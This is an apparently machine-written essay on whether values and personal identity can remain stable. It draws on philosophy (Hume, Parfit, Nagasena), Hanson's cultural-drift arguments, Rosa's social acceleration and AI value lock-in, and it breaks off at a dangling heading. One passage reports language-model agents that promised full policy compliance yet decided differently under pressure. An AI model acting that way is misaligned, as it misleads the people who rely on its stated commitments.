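# Can Values and Identity Stay Stable? The Case That They Cannot, and the Evidence

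## What does it mean for values or an identity to be stable?

Researchers in philosophy, psychology, the study of organisations and artificial intelligence study whether values and identity can be stable, that is, whether a person, an institution or a machine can keep caring about the same things, and remain recognisably itself, while it and its surroundings change. Some writers hold that nothing can once change is rapid enough. Others think that values often last a long time, or that a sufficiently rational agent would deliberately protect its own goals. Much of the disagreement is about words, because "stable", "value" and "identity" each have several meanings, and a statement about them can be obviously true on one reading and false on another.

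### Agents and their values

An agent is anything that chooses its actions to pursue some aim. People are the standard example, and a computer program that plans and carries out tasks by itself also counts. Institutions are a less clear case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes an institution as typically an organisation, such as a university or a company, with a structure of roles that people fill. Each role has its tasks and rules for performing them. An institution also has a culture, which is the informal attitudes and norms of its members, and it usually outlives them. Philosophers dispute whether an institution is literally an agent or whether "the court ruled" is only shorthand for what the judges did. This dispute matters little for the question of stability, because a hospital has purposes either way and one can ask whether they last.

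A final value is something an agent cares about for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it cares about as a means to something else. This use of "final" follows Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999). *A Distinction in Value* uses the word for whatever is valuable as an end, and distinguishes this from "intrinsic" value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties.

Repeatedly asking why something is good helps distinguish ends from means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), someone agrees that it is good to help people in need. Asked why, the person says that help meets those needs, and that meeting them is good because it pleases the people helped. Eventually the answer is "it just is", which marks something whose goodness does not derive from anything else. The entry is about what really is good,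 but the same questions can be asked about whatever an agent happens to care about. If a man wants money for security, and security for its own sake, then security is a final value for him and money is an instrumental one.

Valuing also involves more than holding an opinion. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, the philosopher Agnes Callard treats a value as a bundle of dispositions. She believes square dancing is valuable and is glad it exists, but she has no interest in doing it, so she does not value it in the full sense. Because the belief can outlast the motivation, asking people what they think can miss a change in what they value.

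### Two senses of identity

Numerical identity is being one and the same thing at two times, however much it has changed. Character is the set of traits, values and commitments that make someone the kind of agent they are, and either can persist without the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes one case in which a person's character changes but their numerical identity remains, and another in which the reverse happens. In the first, a woman named Baffles loses much of her memory and her character changes dramatically. Her friends may say she is a different person now, but this presupposes that she existed before and still exists. In the second, some process annihilates a person and replaces them with someone else exactly like them. The replacement has all the same traits and commitments but is a numerically different person.

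Everyday talk of identity usually concerns character, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) observes, and so does most talk of an AI system's identity. The two senses call for different evidence. A woman of 50 may resemble the girl she was at 15 in very few respects, and proof of that says nothing against her being the same human being. (Whether there is any lasting self underneath the changing character is a separate and older puzzle.)

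### Four kinds of stability

"Stability" has the most meanings of the three words. In *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, Grimm and Wissel (1997) examined 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts from ecology alone, and judged the general term "so ambiguous as to be useless". For values and character, it is enough to distinguish four kinds of stability.

*Exact stability* means that a value or trait does not change at all. If v(t) measures that value or trait at time t, then v(t) = v(0) for every t.

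*Bounded stability* is change that stays within a stated limit, over a stated time and range of disturbances. In symbols, |v(t) − v(0)| ≤ ε for every t up to some horizon T. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents, defines an agent's identity similarly, by attributes that stay the same or within ε of each other over a time horizon. An agent can then keep its identity over a week and lose it over a year. Change must be measured from the starting point, v(0), because small changes, each within the limit, can add up. If each new version of an agent differs from the one before it by at most ε, the hundredth new version can still differ from the original by 100ε.

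*Return after a disturbance* is the ability to regain an earlier state. *Resilience as a Unifying Concept* distinguishes this from the ability to maintain a property while the disturbance lasts. Someone who abandons a principle in a panic and takes it up again a month later has returned, but did not stay within any tight limit. A person can also stay within a limit without returning, if their principle loosens slightly under pressure and never tightens again. The article also mentions constancy, which means only that something has not changed so far. A vow that its maker never had occasion to break is constant, but that is weak evidence that its maker would keep it under temptation.

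The Alignment Forum's entry *reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, given the power to modify itself or build a new agent to act in its place, it would create only successors that think similarly in that respect. An agent can approve of its own way of deciding without meeting this definition. For example, a satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected results are good enough, approves of building another satisficer. But it may also approve of building a maximiser, which always takes the best option, because the expected results of that would be good enough too.

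Wanting to keep one's values is also different from managing to keep them. The companion LessWrong entry *preference stability* describes a less advanced agent that would like to improve itself without altering its preferences but does not know how. Such an agent might change its preferences by mistake. Conversely, a person who would gladly swap characters with someone else but cannot may stay much the same for life.

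### How change can hold something steady

Human body temperature shows how a system can be stable in one respect while varying in others. The body stays fairly constant at around 37 °C by sweating when it is warmer and shivering when it is colder (OpenStax). *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes regulated from nonregulated variables. The body has sensors for core temperature, a regulated variable, and keeps it within a limited range. To do so, it changes nonregulated variables such as the rate of sweating and the width of blood vessels in the skin. It compares the sensed temperature with a "set point", and the resulting error signal makes glands, vessels and muscles adjust their output until the error shrinks. If the rate of sweating never varied, core temperature would swing far more with the weather.

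Values can work the same way. A recovering drinker may stay committed to sobriety by changing friends, job and route home. Even many changes in an agent are therefore, on their own, poor evidence that its final values have changed.

Modell and colleagues note that the set point also moves, with fever and with the time of day, and that a changed reading can leave an observer unsure whether something has disturbed the body or its target has changed. In a sauna, a person's temperature rises and the body sweats to bring it down. In a fever, the target itself has risen, and the body shivers to reach it. A clerk who falsifies a record under pressure and is ashamed of it is like the person in the sauna, because the clerk's values are the same as before. If the clerk falsifies records and no longer minds, those values have changed, as the target does in a fever.

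The comparison is limited because, according to Modell and colleagues, a regulatory system must contain a sensor. The body has heat sensors in the skin and brain, but whether people or institutions have anything that detects a shift in their own values is an empirical question.

### What a stability claim has to specify

A bottle on a table rocks back upright after a light tap but falls over after a hard push, so whether it is stable depends on the push. Similarly, a claim that values are stable needs to specify what is being measured, over what time span, and under what range of disturbances. Grimm and Wissel's checklist for ecologists adds the reference state, the level of description and the spatial scale.

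Experiments with AI agents show how much the verdict on stability depends on these choices. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's written persona, memories and rules fixed while replacing the language model underneath. They ran 5,760 trials across 12 regulated domains with three models. When asked in advance, every model answered that it would comply fully with policy, but under pressure the models' decisions differed. The agent's identity therefore survived every replacement if judged by the models' answers, but only some if judged by their decisions. The paper also counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same model. Any noisy measure of values needs a similar threshold, whether it is applied to programs or to people.

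How stable values appear also depends on how strict the criterion is. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports on simulated conversations between AI personas, each assigned a value. It measures drift by comparing a persona's position in its first two conversations with its position over the whole history. Under a strict criterion, 6.4% of personas drifted with Gemma-4-E4B, the least steady model, and 1.9% with GPT-4o, the steadiest. Under a lenient criterion, the figures were 2.4% and 0.8%. Even where few individuals drifted, the spread of values across the simulated population could differ systematically from the intended one. Individual stability therefore doesn't guarantee that a group has the intended mix of values, and Grimm and Wissel warn against this sort of inference from part to whole.

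### Drift, and change that an agent would approve

Dakara, a LessWrong contributor, describes value drift as change over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI system, often in ways nobody originally intended. A narrower definition, which is easier to test, counts only changes in an agent's final values that the agent would not have approved beforehand.

A change in instrumental values that comes from learning a fact is not drift. In *1. Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) imagines someone who likes chocolates, believes there are some in a yellow box, and so values having the box at hand. On discovering that the box is empty, this person stops valuing it but likes chocolates as much as before.

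A club does not ordinarily drift when it amends a rule by the two-thirds vote its constitution requires. But approving a procedure is not quite the same as approving every result it produces. The founders might have accepted the two-thirds rule and still been horrified by a later amendment. Their standards authorised the amendment if they would have stood by it because the vote was fair. If they would instead have taken it as proof that the procedure was broken, the club has drifted even though it followed its rules.

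Ammann distinguishes three forms of genuine value change, and each could fall on either side of this line. Anna replaces one value with another when she comes to think that animals matter morally and stops eating meat. Bob adds compassion to the courage he already prized. Clara used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and she refines that idea to also rule out misleading people with true statements. The earlier Clara would probably have agreed with this change if someone had explained it to her. It is harder to guess whether the earlier Anna would have agreed with hers, and it is often difficult to tell drift from the correct application of an old value.

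A claim that a final value has lasted should name that value beforehand. Ammann considers Garry, who comes to love poetry. An objector replies that Garry valued pleasure all along and has merely found a new way to get it. Sometimes that will be true, but if every change can be explained as a new means to some hidden, permanent end, no observation could ever show that values change, and stability becomes true by definition. Ammann makes a similar complaint about the idea that children already hold their adult values in latent form, because it doesn't help predict what those values will be.

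### How strong is "impossible"?

Like "stable", the word "cannot" has many uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten, including the three in the table below. Under the encyclopedia's standard definition, something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. The encyclopedia's *The Epistemology of Modality* defines something as physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics. The claim that no agent can keep its values has at least four versions, which differ in strength.

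| Strength of the claim | A comparable statement | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic rules stability out | No one can be both a bachelor and married | One coherent description of an agent with stable values |
| Physics rules it out | Nothing can travel faster than light | A description that also fits the laws of nature |
| It is out of practical reach | One cannot get from London to New York in under an hour | A method that works with available means |
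| Nobody has yet observed it | Nobody had climbed Everest before 1953 | One well-documented case |

The strongest version is the easiest to refute, because one consistent story of values or an identity staying stable is enough. The weakest is hardly a claim of impossibility, as the Everest example shows. Evidence for a weaker version does not establish a stronger one. If a thousand institutions lost their purpose, that would show that keeping a purpose is hard, but not that it is physically or logically impossible.

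If the claim is about every agent, it fails at all four strengths. A chess program that doesn't learn ranks positions by the same rule in its ten-thousandth game as in its first. Its goal is exactly stable, and such programs exist. Objecting that the hardware will eventually fail changes the claim to "nothing lasts forever", which isn't specific to values.

The chess program cannot cope with change. If the chess authorities changed how the knight moves, it would keep playing by the old rules. The claim worth testing is therefore the narrower one that no agent can stay competent in a changing world and also keep its final values or character from changing by more than a stated amount over a stated time.

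Competence makes the claim much harder to dismiss, because a competent agent has to change a good deal. *ONLY BEHAVIOUR CAN DESTROY BEHAVIOUR* sets out a principle of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, that a system loses its equilibrium unless its controls are as varied as the disturbances that can displace it. An agent facing new kinds of trouble therefore needs new responses, but its values can stay fixed while its responses change, just as sweating helps keep body temperature fixed. Ammann argues further that an agent with limited powers of thought starts with an incomplete picture of the world, so it will meet situations on which it has no view. In Ammann's judgement, it can form a view of something truly novel only by changing its values. If that is right, no competent agent in an open-ended world can keep its whole set of values exactly stable. Bounded stability is still possible, because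 Bob can take up compassion without becoming less attached to courage.

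## What is the argument that stability is impossible?

An argument against bounded stability has to show that the changes in an agent's values keep adding up until they pass any limit. Writers usually make this case in pieces, and the economist Robin Hanson and the sociologist Hartmut Rosa supply most of them. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. To survive in a changing world, an agent must adapt.
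2. In an agent that learns, nothing walls off its values from what it learns.
3. Adapting therefore shifts its values.
4. The shifts accumulate, because nothing brings the values back.
5. Faster change in the world therefore means faster drift.

### What would have to be true

The first premise holds only if the world keeps producing problems that an agent's old habits cannot solve and that the agent cannot avoid. The relevant evidence is the fate of species, firms and states that failed to adjust, and few people dispute it. But adapting does not always mean changing course. People cling to goals they have chosen, often in ways that look irrational, and Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that this saves mental effort, shields the goal from interference, and keeps up motivation when no reward is in sight. A medical student who reconsidered the choice of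 career after every bad week would probably never qualify. A career is not necessarily a final value, but the example shows that persistence can help an agent cope.

The second premise, about how minds work, would be true if the same machinery held both an agent's knowledge and its values, so that learning a fact or a skill could disturb what the agent cares about. Evidence could come from neuroscience or from the inner workings of AI systems. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that extremely long-lasting values are possible, but they concede that humans seem to store values as "a distributed combination of many heuristics, intuitions, and patterns of thought". If advanced AI did the same, new experiences might occasionally shift its values. The alternative is a goal stored separately from everything the agent learns, like the chess program's fixed rule for ranking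 positions. It is an open question whether a much more capable machine could have such a goal.

Even if both premises are true, the third statement does not quite follow, because values that learning could change may still stay the same through most learning. Someone who takes a Portuguese course could in principle finish it with a different view of what matters in life, but this rarely happens. The argument needs the stronger claim that adapting regularly changes values, and the way to test that claim is to measure an agent's values before and after it has had to adapt.

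Shifts in values accumulate only if nothing corrects them the way the body corrects changes in its temperature. A friend's reproach or a written constitution might correct them. Hanson's candidate is competition between cultures. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, Hanson said in a 2024 talk that there are now far fewer cultures than there were a few centuries ago, and less war and famine to select among them. Harmful changes within a culture therefore go uncorrected. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson is "a bit more optimistic", because capitalism among AI systems might restore strong enough selection. But competition favours whatever values help a culture survive and spread, so it could end what Hanson calls drift without preserving the values the culture started with.

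The last statement, about speed, is simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent adapts r times a year and each adaptation moves a value by d in the same direction. After T years the value has moved by r × d × T, so doubling the pace of adaptation doubles the drift, and a world that changes fast enough will push the value past any limit ε. This assumes that nothing pulls the value back, that the shifts all point the same way, and that they do not shrink as they become more frequent. Comparing values in fast-changing and slow-changing times or places would show whether these assumptions are realistic.

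### Hanson's argument from the record

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) reviews *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill warns that the values governing the world could stop changing, which he calls value lock-in. One reason he gives is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, could copy itself indefinitely and so never die. Whoever controlled it might then impose one set of values permanently.

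Hanson replies that a long life does not guarantee stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. People change their values within a single lifetime. Software can last forever too, but its values often change and it "rots". Hanson also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module, unaffected by everything else it learned.

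This is a good argument against inferring stability from immortality, since one kind of long-lived thing with changing values is enough to refute that inference. It gives much weaker support to the claim that stability is impossible, because a record of failures shows only that keeping the same values is hard.

In *Can Systems Stop Culture Drift?*, Hanson asks whether explicit systems of rules could prevent cultural drift and answers, "In principle yes". Religions with sacred texts resisted changes to their dogmas better than religions had before writing. English changed much more between Shakespeare's *The Tempest* (1611) and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) than it has since, because dictionaries and formal grammars gave people a standard to enforce. Hanson thinks such systems might rot, as law and regulation seem to be doing, but sees little sign of rot in English or most of mathematics.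 In Hanson's view, the main obstacle is that people in modern cultures treat the activists who change norms as heroes and do not want to lock their norms in.

Software is also an awkward example for the argument. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson defends the hypothesis that adapting to one context makes a system more fragile and harder to adapt to the next. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire had objected that Linux, originally written for 386 PCs, now runs much of the internet and has become far more flexible with age. Hanson replies that a system's content is easy to change without disturbing the rest, but its architecture is not. Programs like Linux last because they keep their core architecture while their content grows, though the architecture becomes harder to change as more content depends on it.

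This answer may save the hypothesis about software, but it also lends some support to the view that values can last. If an agent's final values are more like architecture than content, learning could entrench them, because more and more of what the agent knows and does would depend on them. But when a new environment calls for a different architecture, Hanson says, programmers mostly have to start from scratch. An agent with entrenched values might likewise keep them and be replaced by a newer rival.

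### Could the causes of past instability disappear?

Past failures are a poor guide to the future if their causes can be removed. Finnveden and colleagues make this argument about the governments of sovereign states. They attribute past instability to four causes and describe conditions under which each would be absent.

| Cause of instability | Past example | When it would be absent |
|---|---|---|
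| Foreign intervention | Spanish conquistadors and their native allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government, or something similar, leaves no outsiders to intervene |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of communist states | Medicine ends ageing, or AI systems that do not age run the institution |
| New technology and new forms of organisation | Farming favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread | No major inventions remain, or one coalition is too strong for any invention to help its rivals |
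| Internal revolt | Armies launched coups or stood aside while others did | AI systems loyal to the regime replace its human supporters, and the regime far outmatches the population |

How much each cause contributed is uncertain. On ageing, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only four more years. The causes can overlap, and the list may be incomplete. It is meant to show that past instability is not strong evidence that stability will always be impossible, which requires only that the conditions in the last column could be met.

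These conditions are demanding, however. Several require a single dominant power, and others require AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Even if all four causes were removed, learning itself might still shift values, a possibility Finnveden and colleagues treat separately. They suggest, for example, that an institution could consult fresh copies of its original AI systems before important decisions. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, but they admit they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift.

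They are most confident in stability for millions of years on Earth, partly because this is compatible with complete stagnation. If a society stops inventing things, it has little new to learn and so little reason for its values to change. Its values would last because its world had stopped changing. The harder claim, that an agent can keep its values while adapting to new conditions, needs other support.

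### Rosa's theory of social acceleration

Hanson's examples are mostly about institutions and whole cultures, while Rosa's theory concerns individuals and gives a reason to expect the speed of change to matter. In Rosa's *What Is Social Acceleration?*, acceleration means an increase in quantity per unit of time, and it takes three forms. Technical acceleration speeds up transport, communication and production. Social change accelerates when people change such things as jobs, partners and political preferences more often. The pace of life accelerates when people fit more activities into each day. Rosa insists that none of these logically entails the others. Faster machines alone, for example, would leave people with more free time. Anyone who claims that "faster change" destabilises values therefore has to specify which kind of change they mean.

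For identity, the rate of social change matters most. Rosa (2011), in *Terrorists and High-Speed Surfers*, describes its acceleration as a "contraction of the present", where the present is the period during which past experience is a reliable guide to the future. A father's advice about how to earn a living might once have served his grandson, but now it may be out of date before his son retires.

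Rosa uses family and work to divide history into three stages. In early modern society, basic structures changed more slowly than one generation replaced another, and sons typically inherited their fathers' occupations. In "classical" modernity, each generation started its own families and chose its own occupations, but generally only once. In late modernity, jobs and marriages often end well within a lifetime. Rosa cites the sociologist Richard Sennett's finding that the average American worker with an academic education changes position eleven times in forty years. In summarising the theory, Zantvoort places the boundaries between stages at roughly 1800 and 1970, though Rosa writes in his own article that the experience of the latest stage became dominant only after 1989.

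Each stage has its own form of identity. Birth and social rank once determined who a person was. Later, people were expected to find a profession, a family, a faith and a political outlook in adolescence, and then to build on them for life. Rosa argues that such a plan becomes unworkable once the surroundings change several times within a lifetime. People instead acquire a "performative" identity ("situational" in the German summary) and work out who they are from one context and stage of life to the next. Rosa finds this shift in ordinary speech, where people now say that they work as a baker at the moment or attend Catholic services, rather than that they are a baker or a Catholic.

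Rosa writes that stable personal identity is "no longer feasible in the 21st century", but concedes that "most people remain fairly stable in most dimensions of identity". People can no longer take any of these positions for granted, and Rosa says that this makes the parts of an identity unstable even if they never change. This sense of stability differs from bounded stability. A couple who stay married for fifty years in a country with easy divorce have had a stable marriage, although either of them could have ended it at any time.

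Much of Rosa's evidence is also about things other than values. An engineer may change employer eleven times for the sake of the same family, and someone who divorces and remarries may value marriage as much as ever. Changes of religion or political conviction are closer to changes in final values, but Rosa gives no measurements of how often they occur. Rosa describes the article's history of identity as simplified and schematic, and offers it as a yardstick for empirical research.

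Rosa describes four reactions to late modernity, and one of them, the "Fundamentalist", is close to a counterexample to the argument that stability is impossible. The "Surfer" jumps to a new job, city or partner whenever a better one comes along, the "Drifter" suffers the same changes without choosing them, and the "Depressive" is worn out by them. The Fundamentalist instead anchors identity in God or in a political cause, which no layoff or divorce can take away. Rosa allows that such a person could change everything else like a Surfer and still feel rooted, but objects that a faith cut off from daily life and from the times holds a life together poorly and tends to end in opposition to modern society. On Rosa's own account, then, an identity can stay stable through rapid change, but with consequences that few people would want.

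### Must final values change because agents do?

Hanson and Rosa both show that agents change a great deal, but the argument depends on their final values changing, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation about this between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. Hanson said that human values had changed in almost every area, including family, work and religion. Grace suggested that these were mostly instrumental values, and that core values such as experiencing happiness had changed much less.

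Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than people do now. He also argued that people do not know which of their values are fundamental. They cannot tell whether they want profits in order to be liked, or want to be liked in order to make profits. Grace agreed with this.

The second reply weakens both positions. If nobody can tell final values from instrumental ones, Grace cannot be sure that the core has stayed the same, and Hanson cannot be sure that it has changed, because every change on the list might be a new means to an old end. The historical record would then be no evidence for or against the claim that the five-step argument needs it to support.

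In another of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that ancient worship was partly a transaction. Someone who honoured Apollo for practical benefits could stop after learning that there were none, without any change in final values. Hanson answers that people held many attitudes to marriage, family, war and death without seeing them as means to anything. These attitudes are better evidence for Hanson's view. If people keep up a practice after they stop believing that it is useful, they probably value it for its own sake, and if their descendants then abandon it, a final value has probably changed.

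Whether a value seems stable also depends on how broadly one describes it, since almost any value looks fleeting under a narrow enough description and permanent under a broad enough one. Hanson imagines a person who loves a particular song. The song might vanish while people go on enjoying hip hop, hip hop might vanish while they go on enjoying music, and music might give way to some other complex and skilful art. Hanson sees no principle for deciding how broad the description should be.

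### If values do drift, what follows?

A change in final values is drift only if the earlier agent would not have approved of it. In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how much today's values would horrify the ancient Greeks on reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone could have convinced him by explaining why it is wrong, then its abolition was a change he would have endorsed. Hanson thinks competition, chance, and economic and technological change drove such shifts, and that reasoning had little to do with them. But even a change that reasoning didn't cause can be one that earlier people would have approved of.

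Carlsmith then accepts, for the sake of argument, Hanson's view that human values will drift, even without AI, until the future is worthless by present standards. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson would accept descendants with very different values if the alternative were a civilisation that controlled them, stayed in the solar system and slowly decayed. After all, people today are glad that the Greeks did not fix everyone's values in advance.

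Carlsmith considers this the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their own values. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had steered history away from them. He asks instead whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they had left the future alone. If not, their example gives people who care about the future a reason to exert *more* control over its values, while leaving room for changes they would endorse. Carlsmith is uneasy about that conclusion, and credits Hanson with noticing what is uncomfortable about controlling future people's values.

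Neither position fits well with the claim that stability is impossible. Carlsmith argues for more control, which assumes that control could work. Hanson warns in his review of MacAskill that central powers strong enough to limit competition between values might cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. That danger would not exist if nothing could stop values from drifting.

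## Is there a lasting self for stability to belong to?

Hanson and Rosa both start from how much people and cultures change. An older argument doesn't depend on that evidence. It holds that only something that lasts can be stable, and that no self lasts, so nobody's identity can be stable. If this is right, the speed of change makes no difference, and a monk's identity is no more stable than that of a worker on an eleventh job. Philosophers have defended the claim that no self lasts by asking what a person consists of, what people find when they look inward, and what happens to a thing when its matter is gradually replaced.

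### Chariots, perceptions and planks

*The Questions of King Milinda* is a Buddhist dialogue by an unknown author. Access to Insight's *Milindapañha*, an online introduction, dates it to around the beginning of the Common Era. In it, a monk tells the king that people call him Nāgasena, but that this is only a convenient label with no permanent individual behind it. The king asks whether Nāgasena is the hair, the bones, the sensations or the consciousness, and the monk says no each time. The monk then asks the same questions about the pole, axle and wheels of the king's chariot and gets the same answers. The argument runs:

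1. No single part of a person, bodily or mental, is the person.
2. All the parts combined are not the person.
3. Nothing apart from the parts is the person.
4. So the name "Nāgasena" picks out no permanent individual, and people merely use it when the parts occur together.

The second premise is puzzling, because the king ends by saying that a chariot gets its name from having all its parts. *Discussion on the Self in "Milindapañha" on Chariot* (Titlin, 2021) treats the passage as an example of emergentism, the view that a whole is something new that arises from its parts. Mark Siderits reads it as reductionism, the view that a whole is nothing more than its parts. Neither reading allows for a permanent core.

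The king objects that without a permanent individual nobody could deserve praise or blame, and that killing Nāgasena would not be murder. When the king later says that he is not the baby he once was, Nāgasena makes a similar objection. If the king is a different person from that baby, then he never had a mother or a teacher, and courts punish one man for another man's crime. Nāgasena himself holds that a grown man is "neither the same" as the baby "nor another". He compares a life to a lamp that burns all night, although its flame in the first watch is not its flame in the second. He denies that there is a permanent self but still holds people responsible for what they did earlier, because each stage of a life grows out of the one before.

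David Hume reached a similar conclusion by looking inward. His argument in *Of Personal Identity*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), has the following steps:

1. Every real idea comes from some impression, that is, from something a person has felt or perceived.
2. The idea of a lasting self would have to come from an impression that stays the same throughout life.
3. No impression does, because pains, pleasures and passions come and go.
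4. So nobody really has the idea of such a self.

Hume found in himself only a "bundle or collection of different perceptions". He thought people mistake a series of similar and causally linked perceptions for one unchanging thing because their thoughts pass so smoothly along it. He allowed that someone else might perceive a simple, lasting self. In an appendix of 1740, reprinted in *Selections on Personal Identity*, he admitted that his account had led him into a "labyrinth", and that he could neither correct the account nor make it consistent.

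Hume also held that, strictly speaking, a lump of matter loses its identity if even a tiny part is removed. This standard requires exact stability, which hardly anything has for long. But he thought identity in the everyday sense survives a great deal of change. He compared the mind to a republic, which can replace its members, laws and even constitution and still be the same republic, and he concluded that a person can change character "without losing his identity".

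The Ship of Theseus puzzle comes from Plutarch's *Theseus*, which reports that the Athenians preserved the hero's ship by replacing its old timbers with sound ones, and that philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. Those who said it was not could argue that a ship remains the same only if its matter does, and that after enough repairs none of the original matter is left. Human bodies also exchange their matter, so the same reasoning would make an old man a different man from the youth he once was.

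Thomas Hobbes, in *Elements of Philosophy* (1655), rejected this result for people, because the man who sins and the man who is punished would then be different men. But he also rejected sameness of form as the answer. If someone had kept the old planks and put them back together in the same order, there would be two ships with the form of the original, and one ship cannot be two. Hobbes concluded that the question has no answer until we say what kind of thing we are asking about. Socrates in old age is the same man as the infant but not the same body. A city is the same as long as its acts come from the same institution, whoever its citizens are. A ship, however, is matter in a certain shape, so Hobbes counted a fully repaired ship as a new one. A more recent article, *Hobbes' Ship of Theseus*, argues that the reassembled ship is the original, and that the repaired ship can be the original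 if the old parts no longer exist.

These arguments show at most that a person has no permanent, unchanging ingredient. Identity can be stable without one, because stability only requires something that lasts in the way a lamp's light, a republic or a city does. The gas in a flame is replaced from one second to the next, yet the flame's height may vary by less than a millimetre all night.

### What does it take to persist?

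If no permanent ingredient makes someone the same person from one year to the next, memory might. The philosopher John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same being at different times and places. Philosophers often credit him with the memory criterion, which says that a past person is you if you can now remember an experience that person had, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it uncertain whether he held it.

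Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century critic, objected to the memory criterion with the story of a brave officer who, as an old general, had forgotten a flogging he received at school. The encyclopedia gives a modern version in which a student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and as an old woman she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. By the memory criterion, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student is not the old woman. That is impossible, because if x is y and y is z, then x is z.

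Philosophers usually fix this problem by accepting indirect links. Two stages of a life are psychologically *connected* if the later mental states exist largely because of the earlier ones, and psychologically *continuous* if a chain of such connections joins them. The links include lasting beliefs and preferences as well as memories, so a person also persists through dreamless sleep. A long enough chain can still join a woman to a girl whose values she no longer shares.

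The standard objection to explaining personal identity by psychological continuity is a thought experiment in which surgeons transplant the two halves of a patient's brain into two empty heads. Both of the people who wake up are psychologically continuous with the patient, but the patient cannot be both, since they are two people. Many philosophers therefore add that continuity preserves a person only if just one future person has it. But then the patient would survive if the surgeons destroyed one half and die if they saved both, which seems backwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that what people have reason to care about is psychological connection and continuity, whether or not the future person is strictly them.

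Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued against a deep self with a thought experiment called the Combined Spectrum. Surgeons replace some of the cells in Parfit's brain and body with cells that make him more like the actress Greta Garbo at age 30. If they replace only a few, he wakes up with some of Garbo's apparent memories and a new enjoyment of acting. If they replace most of them, the person who wakes up is like Garbo in nearly every way but has a few of Parfit's habits. At the far end of the spectrum, they destroy his body and build a copy of Garbo from new matter.

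The first person in this range is clearly Parfit and the last clearly is not. Either a few extra cells somewhere in between make the difference between his life and his death, although nobody could ever discover which cells, or the question "Is this still Parfit?" has no true answer in the middle cases. Parfit found the second possibility far easier to believe. He called his view Reductionism, which holds that a person's existence consists only in a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events.

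Not everyone accepts this. Reid held that a person's identity, unlike a ship's, never comes in degrees. A soul that is either wholly present or wholly absent would provide the sharp boundary. Parfit replied that the patient's psychology would then change all at once at some point in the range, whereas the evidence suggests that it depends on the brain and can change gradually. If he is right, there may be no date on which a changing person becomes someone else. That doesn't rule out bounded stability, which requires only a stated limit.

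Animalists such as Eric Olson think that people are human organisms, which persist through biological rather than psychological processes. Their main argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that human organisms appear to think. If you were something other than an organism, you and the organism would both be reading this page, and neither could tell which one it was. The standard objection is that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, animalism would imply that you were the organism left behind without a brain. Animalists admit that this is hard to accept but point out that rival views have trouble explaining how anyone was once a foetus.

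The philosopher Marya Schechtman is more interested in which characteristics make someone the person they are. On the narrative views she summarises in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is narrative in form, and a life is unified in the way a story is. Such a view can allow for large changes, since a convert may explain years of unbelief as leading to faith. But a baby has no story to tell about itself, and a woman who can no longer make sense of her life as a story does not stop existing. The narrative view therefore seems better suited to explaining character than numerical identity.

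In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard bases the unity of the self on the need to act: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She grants Parfit, for the sake of argument, that there is no deep self, but argues that a person has only one body to act with. If the two halves of someone's brain tried to move the limbs in contradictory ways, neither action would get done, so the two halves have to work together on a single course. Someone who deliberates must also identify with some principle for choosing among desires. Most of what people choose, such as a career or a friendship, takes time, so to choose these things they have to treat their future selves as themselves.

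Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that replies of this kind to Parfit fail. One difficulty is that the need to act as a single agent may not extend far into the future. Someone building a house has to count on being the same agent until the roof is on, but this gives them little reason to identify with whoever will live in it forty years later. People can also regard themselves as one agent without keeping the same values. Korsgaard explicitly allows that a person can change drastically and remain the same person, provided they bring the change about themselves. A coward who chooses surgery out of a sincere wish to be brave is still the same person afterwards, but someone whose character is entirely the work of a mad surgeon may not be.

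### The Nineteenth Century Russian

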